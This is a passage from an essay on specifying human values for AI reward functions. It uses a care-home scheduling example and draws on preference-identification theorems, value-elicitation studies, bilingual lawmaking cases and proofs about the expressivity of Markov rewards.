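If she is a perfect maximiser of *R*, she goes to room 4, which has the highest number in the middle column. A perfect minimiser of −*R* also goes to room 4, because −3 is the lowest number in the right-hand column. The same holds for whole mornings of visits. Changing the sign of every reward changes the sign of every return, so the plan with the highest return under *R* has the lowest return under −*R*:

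$$\arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}[G_R] = \arg\min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}[G_{-R}]$$

The two carers would act identically in every building every day, but a machine designed to help them would have to do opposite things. If it inferred that the carer valued −*R* but pursued it incompetently, it would "correct" her by sending her to room 12.

The example works for any planner, however biased. Armstrong and Mindermann define a negative planner that treats each reward function as the original planner would treat its opposite. Pairing the negative planner with −*R* reproduces the person's behaviour exactly, mistakes included. In their most general theorem, they prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof is that, for any policy π, a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs π can be paired with any reward function.

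They then apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how serious this could be. Whatever the machine does, its shortfall would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

Other ambiguities in learning from behaviour are milder. Doubling every reward leaves the best plan unchanged, so confusing the two versions does no harm. Some reward functions fit the same behaviour in one setting, but a machine can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in many settings. More settings would not help with the carer who minimises −*R*, because that carer would act the same as one who maximises *R* in all of them.

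### Why simpler explanations do not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the theory. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are useless. In one, the carer wants nothing and simply acts as she does. In another, at each moment she wants only to do exactly what she is about to do. Any complete explanation must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, and these two add almost nothing to that minimum. The version with the signs reversed is about as short as the true explanation, since inserting two minus signs takes only a few extra characters.

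The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the true explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of someone's values is more complex than the useless ones, and support this with examples such as the effect of social security numbers on the prices students would pay. Labelling that effect a bias is easier than explaining it fully, which would require saying how far the number moved each student's price and why it moved some goods more than others. People also disagree, across cultures and within them, about what counts as irrational, so behaviour alone does not determine what is irrational.

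The argument does not imply that physicists can't find laws, even though one could also describe the history of the universe with a "law" that merely lists everything that happens. A physicist who wants only predictions can use any split between laws and starting conditions that predicts correctly, but a machine that is supposed to help the carer needs the right split between aims and methods, because it has to improve the methods and leave the aims alone.

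Looking inside the person could help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one hand can beat, and Bob has been betting as if he had it. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and expects to win because of the cards. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, hopes to flatter him by losing, and expects to lose because of how he is behaving. The two reward functions are opposites. If Alice were a program, a reader could tell from the code whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Even then, the reader would have to trust that the variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no named variables.

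### Assumptions that narrow the options

People guess one another's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They see "no reason for despair" and hope that a machine given a few of these assumptions could infer the rest from data.

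The very modest assumption that people tend to get more of what they want than they would by acting at random rules out the carer who minimises −*R*, but it doesn't settle subtler cases. A carer who always visits the nearest room first may care about saving her back, or she may underestimate how long the man at the end of the corridor has been waiting.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a stronger assumption called resource rationality, which treats people as making good use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits save the effort of planning, for example, and someone who overestimates the chance of a dramatic event may be using a sensible shortcut for judging risks. A model based on this assumption predicts particular kinds of mistakes and gives more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. The carer's nearest-room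 habit would count for little if she formed it in a rush, but for more if she kept it after studying the floor plan without hurry.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that this may avoid the problem of identifying preferences, but they do not prove it. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice.

Asking people what they want also depends on an assumption, since speech is part of behaviour. The theorem doesn't rule out that a resident who says she hates waiting is a perverse planner who loves it. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter proposed first learning how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learning their values only from lives of that kind. The essay's author said this assumes people could be mistaken about everything except how they want their lives to go.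 The author thought this assumption was better than most but could still be wrong. The commenter agreed, saying he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go.

None of this refutes the discovery view, because a fact can exist even if one kind of evidence can't establish it. But the engineer must decide which of the residents' actions count as mistakes before she can infer their values from observation.

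### Values that change when people put them into words

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in the 1970s that when someone puts a vague sense of what matters into words, the words partly shape it. He still thought the words could be wrong, because a person can describe her own motives in a way that distorts them or flatters her, and can come to see that she has. There is something for her words to be faithful to, but it changes as she looks for them. The same might be true of laws drafted in several languages at once.

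Suppose one daughter first says that dignity means never being washed by someone you have refused. As she talks, she remembers that her mother refused this carer because he used to chat to a colleague over her head while he undressed her. The daughter now says that dignity means being treated as someone who is present. She recognises this as what had been bothering her, although it doesn't report the view she held that morning. The new wording also changes the problem, because the home might be able to send the carer promptly and teach him to talk to the woman he is washing.

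Taylor called a step like this an epistemic gain. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that the later view corrects an error or omission in the earlier one, and that people can recognise the improvement without agreeing on an ultimate standard of right and wrong. On the articulation view, a specification is mistaken if it leaves out what moved the daughter to speak, or commits to a wording she would drop after a little more thought. Her endorsement is part of the evidence against such errors, but it also helps settle what the value is, so an engineer cannot measure accuracy first and ask for approval afterwards. The engineer also cannot treat approval as final, since the daughter might have approved her first wording too.

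Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a related argument against treating preferences as the basic facts about what people value. In the mathematics of choice, a preference is only an ordering of two options. It might stand for a tendency to choose one, a liking for it, or a considered judgment in its favour, but none of these readings gives the person's reasons for the ranking. Without those reasons, a machine has little basis for predicting what the person would endorse in a new case. For example, a resident's preference for an 8 o'clock wash over a 7 o'clock one doesn't show whether she would mind a different carer.

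The reasons usually involve what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. "Health", "humour" and "dignity" are examples, while "better" is thin because it only evaluates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a machine can treat thick concepts as simple measurements to feed into a reward function. To judge whether an action was helpful, for instance, one must work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it.

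They propose modeling a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options under each concept separately. She then weighs the evaluations against one another, if she can, and may leave some options unranked. Finally, she acts on the resulting ranking. This model distinguishes two ways the families might disagree. Both may agree that the soiled bed is worse for comfort and the unwanted carer worse for privacy, but weigh the two differently. Or they may disagree about what privacy requires of a carer. An engineer who recorded only which option each family preferred could not tell these disagreements apart.

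Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a complete list of comparisons would be impossibly long, and would still give little guidance in situations it did not cover. This is their answer to the defence a supporter of preferences could offer, that enough comparisons would reveal the weights and the concepts together. A harder objection to their proposal is that people's stated reasons may not be what moved them, as when volunteers fluently defended moral views they had rejected. They acknowledge in a footnote that some psychologists deny that reasons usually cause actions, but reply that reasons can still justify an action, and that a machine should look for justified grounds. This reply shifts their proposal from describing what people value towards working out what people could defend.

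### Questions that stay open until somebody decides

Ruth Chang, a philosopher who studies hard choices, thinks two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. Her test is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose the second family, pressed to compare the bed with the unwanted carer, cannot say either is worse. If the two were exactly equal, cutting the wait from forty minutes to thirty-eight would make one option better. If the family still can't say, the options were not equal. Chang calls such options "on a par". In her view, a person whose reasons don't settle the choice can commit herself to one option and so give herself a reason she did not have before.

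The family in the test may instead be unsure which is worse, and two minutes may be too little to overcome their doubt. In that case an answer could exist without their knowing it, as the discovery view holds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with Chang. They cite experiments that found gaps in people's preferences, and give the example of someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom. But a person may be unable to rank two options even though one would be better for her.

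Chang also holds that a more comprehensive value sometimes determines how to balance two others, such as when to put honesty ahead of tact, so not every conflict calls for a bare decision. The families might find such a value for dignity, and then they would not need to make one.

In the online essay *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong compares two questions that nobody can settle completely. One is whether a teapot is floating between the orbits of Earth and Mars. The other is who won the 1986 World Cup match between Argentina and England, in which the referee allowed a goal that Diego Maradona scored with his hand. The teapot is either there or not, even if nobody looks. We already have every relevant fact about the match, and the answer depends on whether "won" means winning officially or within the rules.

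Armstrong thinks that much research on learning values presents a procedure as an imperfect way of estimating people's true reward function, when the procedure in fact defines what will count as their values. He thinks this affects how researchers respond to flaws. Those who believe in a true reward function will try to make the procedure converge on it, although nobody has defined it. He would have them ask instead whether the procedure is a good definition of people's values, even if they believe that moral facts exist.

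On the decision view, no rule about the soiled bed could have been inaccurate before the families met. A rule can still be wrong if it misrecords what they decided or comes from someone with no right to decide. The candidate reward function has the second fault. The engineer settled the families' question before either family had heard it, by fixing the two penalties, and presented the result as a translation of the manager's sentence. The view also treats many cases as already settled. For example, if a carer whom the resident accepts is free, sending the one she refused is clearly a mistake.

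### Interviews that produce a moral graph

Some researchers have built systems on the expectation that people will work out their values while stating them. Klingefjord and colleagues drew on both Taylor and Chang in designing one called Moral Graph Elicitation. Following Taylor, they define a value as a criterion that people use in choosing and that matters to them for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion reflects something she cherishes.

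The language model GPT-4 interviews each participant about how a chatbot should answer a difficult question. If she replies with a slogan, it asks about choices she has made herself and what she attended to at the time. It then writes a "values card" with a title and a list of what she attends to, and she can ask for changes. Next, GPT-4 writes short stories about imaginary people who move from one value to another, and participants say whether each person became wiser. When a majority agrees that the person did, the system draws an arrow from the first card to the second for that kind of situation. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph. An algorithm originally designed to rank web pages then finds the highest-ranked values, counting indirect support as well as direct votes.

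The trial involved 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions, about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, or a request to describe the weapons that rioters used on 6 January 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a card. The result had 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small loop.

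Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. The scores were higher than in two comparison exercises, with 300 people each, in which participants submitted short comments and voted on them. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the trial tested whether people agreed with the specification, not how a model that followed it would behave.

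### Dialogues about respect

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a separate reward model for each person. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, shows a user several varied examples of a machine's behaviour and asks her to explain what is right or wrong with each. A language model, GPT-3.5 in the experiments, guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she might consider. She says why each feature does or doesn't matter, and may revise her earlier answers.

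The system then asks about the example it finds hardest to classify. For each example τ, the language model gives a probability *p*(1|τ) that the user would call it respectful and *p*(0|τ) that she would not. Its uncertainty is

$$U(\tau) = 1 - |p(1 \mid \tau) - p(0 \mid \tau)|$$

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1, so the system would ask about the first example. The finished reward model is the same language model, which judges new behaviour using the whole conversation as context.

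In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether a simulated farm worker behaved respectfully while picking apples in a small grid of orchards, each with its own owner. Together they used twelve features. One person cared only about whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

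After the dialogue, participants labelled 50 new scenarios, and Blair and colleagues used 20 of these to compare the system with a version that left out the reflective dialogue. For the farm, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on respectful and disrespectful cases, on which guessing scores 50%. The reflective system scored 68% and the other 59%. For the car, the reflective system's plain accuracy was 65% and the other's was 53%, but with nine people the size of the gain is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 27 points.

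The researchers also trained small neural networks on the participants' labels alone. For the farm, networks trained on 30 labels from one person reached 59%, while a network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance, which suggests that people meant different things by respect. For the car, the networks reached 79% for individuals and 77% for the group, well above the reflective system. But they needed up to 30 labels per person, while the dialogue used six examples. Conversation therefore has the clearest advantage when people disagree and examples are scarce, as would be the case in a home with thirty residents.

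### What participants' approval can show

The system seems to have done more than record definitions of respect. In the Waterloo interviews, several participants said that its suggestions had led them to revise theirs, though others kept their original views. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection, but it complicates their accuracy figures because the participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue. If the system suggests that picking up rubbish is respectful, and a participant then starts to count it, her later labels will match a model that was given the conversation. The version without reflection was given no such conversation, so part of the gain may come from the system's influence on the labels. Collecting labels before the dialogue as well as after it would help to measure how much.

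Moral Graph Elicitation gives GPT-4 more opportunities to influence the result. The model conducts the interview, words the card and writes the stories, and it is instructed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. In one story, a person who wanted to instil discipline in a child realises that curiosity is a stronger source of achievement. Participants who approve of the change may be recognising an insight or responding to a well-told story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk and call for research on how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by showing half the participants an equally persuasive story in which the person moves from curiosity to discipline.

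The cards can also drift from what people said. When a participant's card resembled an existing one, the system showed her the existing card and asked how well it represented her. In a later check, 95% said the shared card represented them well. But in one published interview, a woman accepted a card she had first objected to. She began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The interviewer produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which the chatbot should help users follow their own religious beliefs. She objected that helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow theirs would violate her faith. The interviewer told her twice that the card concerned only her own dealings with the chatbot, although the graph combines everyone's cards into one guide. She then accepted it "only with fellow Christians", and the interviewer thanked her for submitting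 her value.

Klingefjord and colleagues present this interview as a success because it moved from a slogan to the commitments behind it. It did draw out her trust in the Bible and her regret at how she had once thought about a possible pregnancy. But the card omits her claim that abortion kills a person and the restriction she insisted on, and a translator would have to defend leaving such things out of a text.

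The finding that 89% of people called their value's position fair needs similar caution. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues seem to use it to say that people endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. But people can consider the result fair and still prefer their own value, as voters on the losing side of a fair election can.

If values are there to be discovered, such approval reports them, and an outside influence can corrupt the report. To define that corruption, Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a machine overrides someone's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that function badly. But they admit that this definition has no natural baseline, since a machine that merely failed to make her perfectly rational would also count as overriding her. Applying the definition also requires already knowing the reward function that the interview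 was supposed to find.

If values take shape as people articulate them, an interviewer can't avoid some influence, and a good interviewer is one who helps people reach a result they still endorse when they think again. Participants in both trials answered soon after a single session, so their approval is little evidence that they would still endorse the result on reflection. If approval is a decision, it can settle an open question, but only when people know what they are deciding. The woman who was told that her card applied only to her did not know what she was deciding.

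The care home could run its own test by having the engineer interview half of each family with a program that raises privacy first, and the other half with one that raises comfort first. If they all arrived at the same rule and still held it a month later, the order of questions would not explain their agreement, though a bias common to both programs might. If the halves signed different rules with equal conviction, their choices would mainly reflect which value was raised first, and the manager would still not know which carer to send.

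## Translations that also lack a finished original

The families may have had no finished view of the soiled bed when the engineer asked them. That would set value specification apart from translation only if translators always had a finished original. The translator of the signed Dutch contract has one, but some people write matching texts in two languages before either is finished. The best-documented examples are laws. If people can do this reliably, an unfinished source is an ordinary working condition, and an engineer could learn from how they cope with it.

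### Two versions of a law, written together

Since 1867, Canada's constitution has required Parliament to enact federal laws in English and French, and both versions have equal authority. Until the late 1970s, the French version was translated from the English. Luc Vachon, a federal drafter interviewed in the Department of Justice Canada's *We are Justice*, says that a translator often did this at the last minute, without access to the experts behind the bill, and followed the English wording so closely that the French was hard to understand.

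The replacement is co-drafting. According to the Privy Council Office's *Guide to Making Federal Acts and Regulations*, two drafters work on a bill from beginning to end, one in each language, and neither version is a translation of the other. If the French drafter can't express a clause in natural French, the English may change. Instructing officers from the department that wants the law read both versions on screen and ask for changes as the drafters type. Specialists in legal language later compare the two versions again.

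The government's policy, which could be seen as the original that both versions translate, is usually unfinished when drafting begins. Cabinet normally approves drafting instructions before the work starts, but the guide describes these as usually quite general and recommends that they leave room for developing the details. The officers supply those details, which gives the department a chance to think its proposals through. If a problem raises policy questions Cabinet never considered, the department has to take it back to Cabinet.

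So the drafters start with a partly finished source and complete it by asking its owners questions, much as the engineer did when she asked the families about the bed. But a family can be wrong about what their mother cared about, whereas Cabinet can't misreport the government's policy on a new point, because its answer becomes the policy.

Drafters may not always follow the guide. In an exchange on openparliament.ca, one member of Parliament suggested that officials actually write a bill in whichever language most people in the room speak and then translate it immediately. If so, the second drafter would have an original to work from. A drafting official, however, assured a committee that the two versions are written at the same time.

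### Four versions of a butter coupon

The European Union legislates in 24 languages. Its officials translate while they draft, so a working original usually exists, but it has no special standing once the law is in force. In *Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita* (1982), the European Court of Justice set out when a country's highest court may interpret European law without first referring the question to it. One exception applies when the answer is obvious, but the national judges must be convinced that it would be equally obvious to courts in the other member states. The court added that all language versions are equally authentic and that interpreting a provision therefore involves comparing them, so an Italian judge can't rely on the Italian text alone, even if it is clear.

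The Court had faced a disagreement between language versions thirteen years earlier, in *Stauder v City of Ulm* (1969). In February 1969 the European Commission tried to reduce a butter surplus by allowing member states to sell butter cheaply to people on certain welfare schemes. Buyers had to hand over a coupon, which was meant to keep the butter from reaching anyone else. The German and Dutch versions required a coupon issued in the buyer's name, while the French and Italian versions required only an "individualised" coupon, which could carry a number instead.

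Germany followed the German text. Its coupons were attached to a stub showing the holder's name and address, and shopkeepers could accept them only with the stub. Erich Stauder, who qualified for the butter under a scheme for people disabled in the war, objected to revealing his name to a shopkeeper and sued. An administrative court in Stuttgart asked the Court of Justice whether the requirement was compatible with the general principles of Community law.

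The Court read all four versions together to find what the Commission had intended and what the measure was for, rather than count versions, which would have produced a tie. It reasoned that the Commission could not have meant to impose stricter duties in some countries than in others, and that the most liberal reading should prevail so long as it achieved the measure's aims. A coupon could achieve them by identifying the buyer without naming him, so the decision allowed member states to print names but did not require them to.

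The drafting history supported the same conclusion. The Commission's draft had mentioned a card showing the buyer's identity, and a committee deleted those words in January, but officials forgot to delete them from the final German and Dutch texts. The Commission amended both versions in July, while the case was still pending.

This history weakens *Stauder* as an example of translation without an original. On the disputed point, all four versions should have followed the committee's amendment, and two did not. The Court also had evidence of purpose that did not depend on any one version. *Multilingualism and Multijuralism* argues that equally authentic versions are an advantage because readers can pin down a law's meaning by comparing them. That works when the versions are meant to say the same thing. If the Commission had never considered whether shopkeepers should see names, comparing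 the four texts would have shown the judges that the question was open, and they would have had to settle it themselves.

### A narrower law than Parliament intended

A court can also settle the meaning of a law while accepting that the legislature meant something else. In *R. v. Daoust* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada heard the case of a pawnshop owner and his manager, who had bought goods from an undercover officer, believing the goods were stolen. Prosecutors charged them with laundering the proceeds of crime. The English and French versions of the offence listed the same forbidden acts, except that the English added "or otherwise deals with".

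The Court applied the shared meaning rule. When one version is ambiguous, judges adopt the reading that the other version supports. When both are clear but one is narrower, the shared meaning is normally the narrower one, and judges then check whether it is consistent with Parliament's intention. The legislative history showed that Parliament had intended the broader English offence. The Court still chose the narrower French version, because judges can follow an intention found in the history only if the text can reasonably support it. The Court also held that a buyer does not "transfer possession" of goods, which the charge had alleged, and it upheld the acquittals.

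Parliament settled the matter by amending the French so that it, too, covered any dealing with the proceeds (MacKay, 2005, *Legislative Summary for Bill C-53*). The amendment became law in November 2005.

Sullivan (2010), in *Some Problems with the Shared Meaning Rule*, objects to presuming that legislators intended whatever the two versions have in common. If one text clearly states a broad rule and the other clearly states a narrow one, there is no reason to think legislators meant the narrow one. She would reserve the presumption for cases where one version is ambiguous. She thinks the result in *Daoust* was right, but for a different reason, which is that people should not go to prison under a criminal law broader than the version they could read. When a law confers benefits, automatically preferring the narrow version helps nobody and surprises everyone who relied on the broad one.

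The care home could easily run into this problem. It might post a notice saying residents may refuse help from any carer, while its reward function penalises sending an unwanted carer only at washing time. The two versions share only a right to refuse help with washing. A resident who read the notice and refused a carer's help with dressing would find that the program had sent that carer anyway. Sullivan argues that people should be able to rely on the version they can read, which for nearly everyone in the building is the notice.

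European readers run the same risk. Schilling (2010), in *Beyond Multilingualism*, reports that equally authentic versions quite commonly differ in meaning when read alone. He thinks applying one interpretation to everyone has produced fair results in the cases that reached the Court, but is inadequate where a citizen had every reason to trust the version she read.

### Interpreting a sentence before it ends

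A simultaneous interpreter also works from an unfinished source, since she begins speaking a few seconds after the speaker does. German often puts the decisive verb last, so a delegate may name the committee, the butter proposal and the day of the vote before saying whether the committee adopted or rejected the proposal. In English, that verb has to come much sooner. The interpreter can wait and hold the details in memory, open with a neutral phrase such as "as for the butter proposal", or guess the verb from what the delegate has said and correct herself if she is wrong.

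These methods would suit specifying values that change over time. The engineer could keep early rules provisional, avoid commitments that are hard to reverse, and correct the penalties as residents say more about their days.

But the interpreter will hear the missing verb whatever she guesses, because the delegate already knows how the committee voted. When an engineer asks a daughter about dignity, the question may help to form her answer. Other sources never resume, like the two women who lost their speech and can't add anything to their earlier refusals. If a speaker breaks off before the verb, the interpreter can leave the sentence incomplete, but the program has to either send the carer a woman refused or leave her in a soiled bed.

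### Translating for a purpose

Hans Vermeer, a German translation scholar, questioned in the late 1970s whether translators should take the original as their standard. Under his skopos theory, named after the Greek word for an aim, the main test of a translation is how well it serves its purpose for the people who will use it. The client sets out that purpose in a brief. Vermeer regarded the original as an offer of information, from which the translator takes what the purpose requires. A good translation of a fire safety leaflet may therefore be three short sentences if it is for residents with dementia, but it needs every clause if it is for a lawyer suing over a fire.

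By this standard, the vagueness of the manager's sentence matters less. The sentence is an offer of information, and the engineer succeeds if the residents can accept the mornings that follow. A reward function could match every word of the instruction and still fail, for instance by making everyone wait equally long for help they needed immediately.

Critics of Vermeer complained that a translator who can depart so far from the original is no longer translating. Christiane Nord, who worked in the same tradition, accepted part of the complaint and added a duty of loyalty. A translator must not attribute to an author a meaning the author would reject, or mislead readers about what kind of translation they are getting. A reward function tuned to reduce overtime would violate this duty if the home presented it as the residents' idea of dignity, even if the manager had asked for less overtime.

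The theory helps the engineer less than it first seems to, because it relies on the brief for the guidance that the original used to provide. A client can usually say what a leaflet is for without having settled its wording. But the purpose of this reward function is to produce mornings that respect what residents value, and nobody can state that purpose in any detail without saying what the residents value, so the engineer would need an answer about the soiled bed before she could write the brief.

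### What the care home could borrow

Bilingual laws depend on people who read both versions, because nobody else will see where they diverge, as a witness told Canadian legislators (openparliament.ca). In the care home, the manager reads the sentence and the engineer reads the function. A nurse might learn to read both, although in tests people often misjudge what a formal specification allows. Stauder could see his name on the stub, but a resident who waits too long for a wash can't see that the reason was a low penalty for unequal waits.

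The home could more easily create a body to settle disputes, such as a panel of residents, relatives and carers. Like the judges in *Stauder*, the panel could look past a rule's wording to its purpose, and the engineer could amend a penalty in an afternoon. This may be enough for deciding how thirty people should share a few carers, because the residents may never have had a joint view, and a fair decision would give them one that the function could faithfully represent.

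The panel would have less authority over what a particular woman valued. Suppose one of the two women had decided, years before her stroke, that she would rather lie in a soiled bed than let that carer undress her. A panel that ruled the other way would set a policy for the home, but it would be wrong about what she valued, however fair its procedure. On the discovery view, the panel could make this mistake in any case it heard. On the decision view, it could do so only where a resident had already made up her mind.

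Canadian drafters can also go back to the authors. The engineer can do the same with the manager, the families and most of the residents, provided she asks without suggesting the answer. She can't ask the two women, and their families can only report or guess. Even the residents who can speak have no agreed procedure like Cabinet's for answering together, unless the home sets one up.

Co-drafted laws often begin without a finished source text, so the lack of one does not distinguish specifying values from translating. The two still differ in who may complete what is unfinished. Legislators are entitled to complete a law, and both versions must then express what they decide. A care home can likewise entitle its residents to complete the rules they share, but when a value belongs to one person, only she may complete it, so nobody else can decide the missing part for either of the two women.

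## What a reward function cannot express

Suppose the residents in rooms 4 and 9 have firmly agreed that being treated "alike" means both getting the early slot for morning visits or both getting the late one, and they don't mind which. For this value, the engineer has a finished source text and only has to translate it into a reward function.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues also describe reward design as translation. A designer called Alice has a task in mind and tries to translate it into rewards for Bob, a learning agent who maximises the reward he receives. They wanted to test the reward hypothesis, computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. So they asked whether a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action, can express every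 task Alice might choose.

Whether a reward function can express a value depends on what reward functions mean. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow the distinction between a sentence's form and its meaning from linguistics. On their account, a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and the meaning of a reward function is the ranking of policies it produces. Two reward functions are then paraphrases if they rank all policies the same way, and a value is inexpressible if no reward function produces that value's ranking of policies.

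### Two rooms and two visiting times

The program plans the visit to room 4 and then the visit to room 9. For each it chooses the early slot, *a*, or the late slot, *b*. The state records only which room it is planning, and room 9 always follows room 4 whatever the program chose. A Markov reward for this problem consists of four numbers, one for each room and slot. The four possible policies have these returns:

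$$V(aa) = R_4(a) + \gamma R_9(a) \qquad\qquad V(bb) = R_4(b) + \gamma R_9(b)$$

$$V(ab) = R_4(a) + \gamma R_9(b) \qquad\qquad V(ba) = R_4(b) + \gamma R_9(a)$$

The residents want *aa* and *bb* to be optimal and the other two policies not to be. If *aa* is optimal, it does at least as well as *ba*. Those policies differ only in room 4, so *R*<sub>4</sub>(*a*) must be at least *R*<sub>4</sub>(*b*). If *bb* is optimal, it does at least as well as *ab*, so *R*<sub>4</sub>(*b*) must be at least *R*<sub>4</sub>(*a*). The two slots therefore have the same reward in room 4. Comparing *aa* with *ab*, and *bb* with *ba*, shows the same for room 9, unless γ is 0, in which case room 9 doesn't affect the return. Either way, all four policies have the same return, so maximizing it does not rule out the unequal rosters.

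The residents might settle for less, and ask only that both equal rosters score higher than both unequal ones. That fails too, because the returns always satisfy

$$V(aa) + V(bb) = V(ab) + V(ba)$$

Each side contains the same four rewards. Two numbers can't both be larger than two others that have the same sum.

Now let the state also record which slot room 4 received. When the program plans room 9, it is in one of two states, "room 4 early" or "room 4 late", and the reward can treat them differently. The engineer pays 1 point if the second slot matches the first and nothing otherwise. With γ at 0.9, the returns are:

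| Room 4 | Room 9 | Reward for the second choice | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 1 | 0.9 |
| Late | Late | 1 | 0.9 |
| Early | Late | 0 | 0 |
| Late | Early | 0 | 0 |

Now only the equal rosters are optimal. The reward is still Markov because the present state includes the earlier choice.

### Three ways of stating a task

Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this case, in which the acceptable policies choose a different action in each of two states. They prove that, for each of three ways of stating a task, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. Alice may list the acceptable policies. She may partly rank the policies, calling some great, some good and some to be avoided. Or she may partly rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, as in "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get halfway within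 twenty". The theorem doesn't imply that every environment has such a task.

Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, with any direction allowed. No Markov reward ranks the four policies of always moving left, right, up or down above every policy that mixes directions. A reward also can't separate two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches, even if Alice accepts one and rejects the other. This failure is less troubling, because few people would want a reward to make that distinction.

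To see how common the problem is, the researchers generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. At nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The tasks were random, so we can't infer from these shares how many human values have the same problem.

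They also give a test for whether a suitable reward exists. It runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The test compares the acceptable policies with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. For each of these policies, it computes how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state, giving less weight to later occasions. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the unknown reward for that action in that state. All acceptable policies must have the same return, and it must be higher than every neighbour's. These requirements are linear equations and inequalities, which standard software can solve or prove unsolvable.

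Checking the neighbours is enough because any policy can be made optimal by improving one choice at a time. Starting from a distant unacceptable policy, those improvements must pass through a neighbour, so if the neighbours score too low, the distant policy does too. For thirty residents with two slots each, "all early or all late" has two acceptable policies and sixty neighbours, out of about a billion possible rosters. Applying the test to this case would show that no reward exists.

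*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to write a reward function for any single policy that is deterministic and needs no memory: the agent gets +1 when it does what the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. The engineer could do this for "early for both", and the residents would be treated alike. But if a carer called in sick and room 9 lost its early slot, the program would still visit room 4 early, because that earns a point, and room 9 late. The residents would have wanted both visits late. The engineer must also know the right action in every state beforehand, so the program has nothing left to work out.

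### The worst-off resident, gambles and locked doors

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give another reason to care about the whole ranking of policies. Programs rarely find the best policy in complicated environments, so a reward also has to rank the flawed ones correctly. Skalse and Abate find that, by this stricter standard, Markov rewards can express almost none of the tasks in several useful classes.

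One class of objectives has several rewards, such as one for each resident, and a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward reproduces the rule's ranking, so does some fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards. No fixed weighted sum reproduces the ranking for "Do the best you can for whoever is worst off", so no single Markov reward does either. Suppose the carers have ten spare hours, and each hour adds 1 to the return of the resident who gets it. The weights *w*<sub>4</sub> and *w*<sub>9</sub> set how much each resident counts.

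| Plan | Room 4 | Room 9 | Worst-off resident | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to room 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10*w*<sub>4</sub> |
| Five hours each | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5*w*<sub>4</sub> + 5*w*<sub>9</sub> |
| All to room 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10*w*<sub>9</sub> |

The rule ranks the even split first, but no choice of weights can do the same, because the even split's weighted sum is always the average of the other two options' sums. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to economist John Harsanyi's 1955 proof that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The candidate reward function for the care home penalises unequal waits, but only because the state shows how long everyone has been waiting at that moment, so it can't compensate a resident for a month of long waits.

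Caution about risk is also hard to express. Someone may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second averages 5.5. Economists model this by taking the square root of the total, or applying another curve that flattens as the total grows. An engineer can't get the same effect by taking the square root of each reward. Two rewards of 8 have the same total as a single reward of 16, but the square roots of the two 8s add up to about 5.7, while the square root of 16 is 4.

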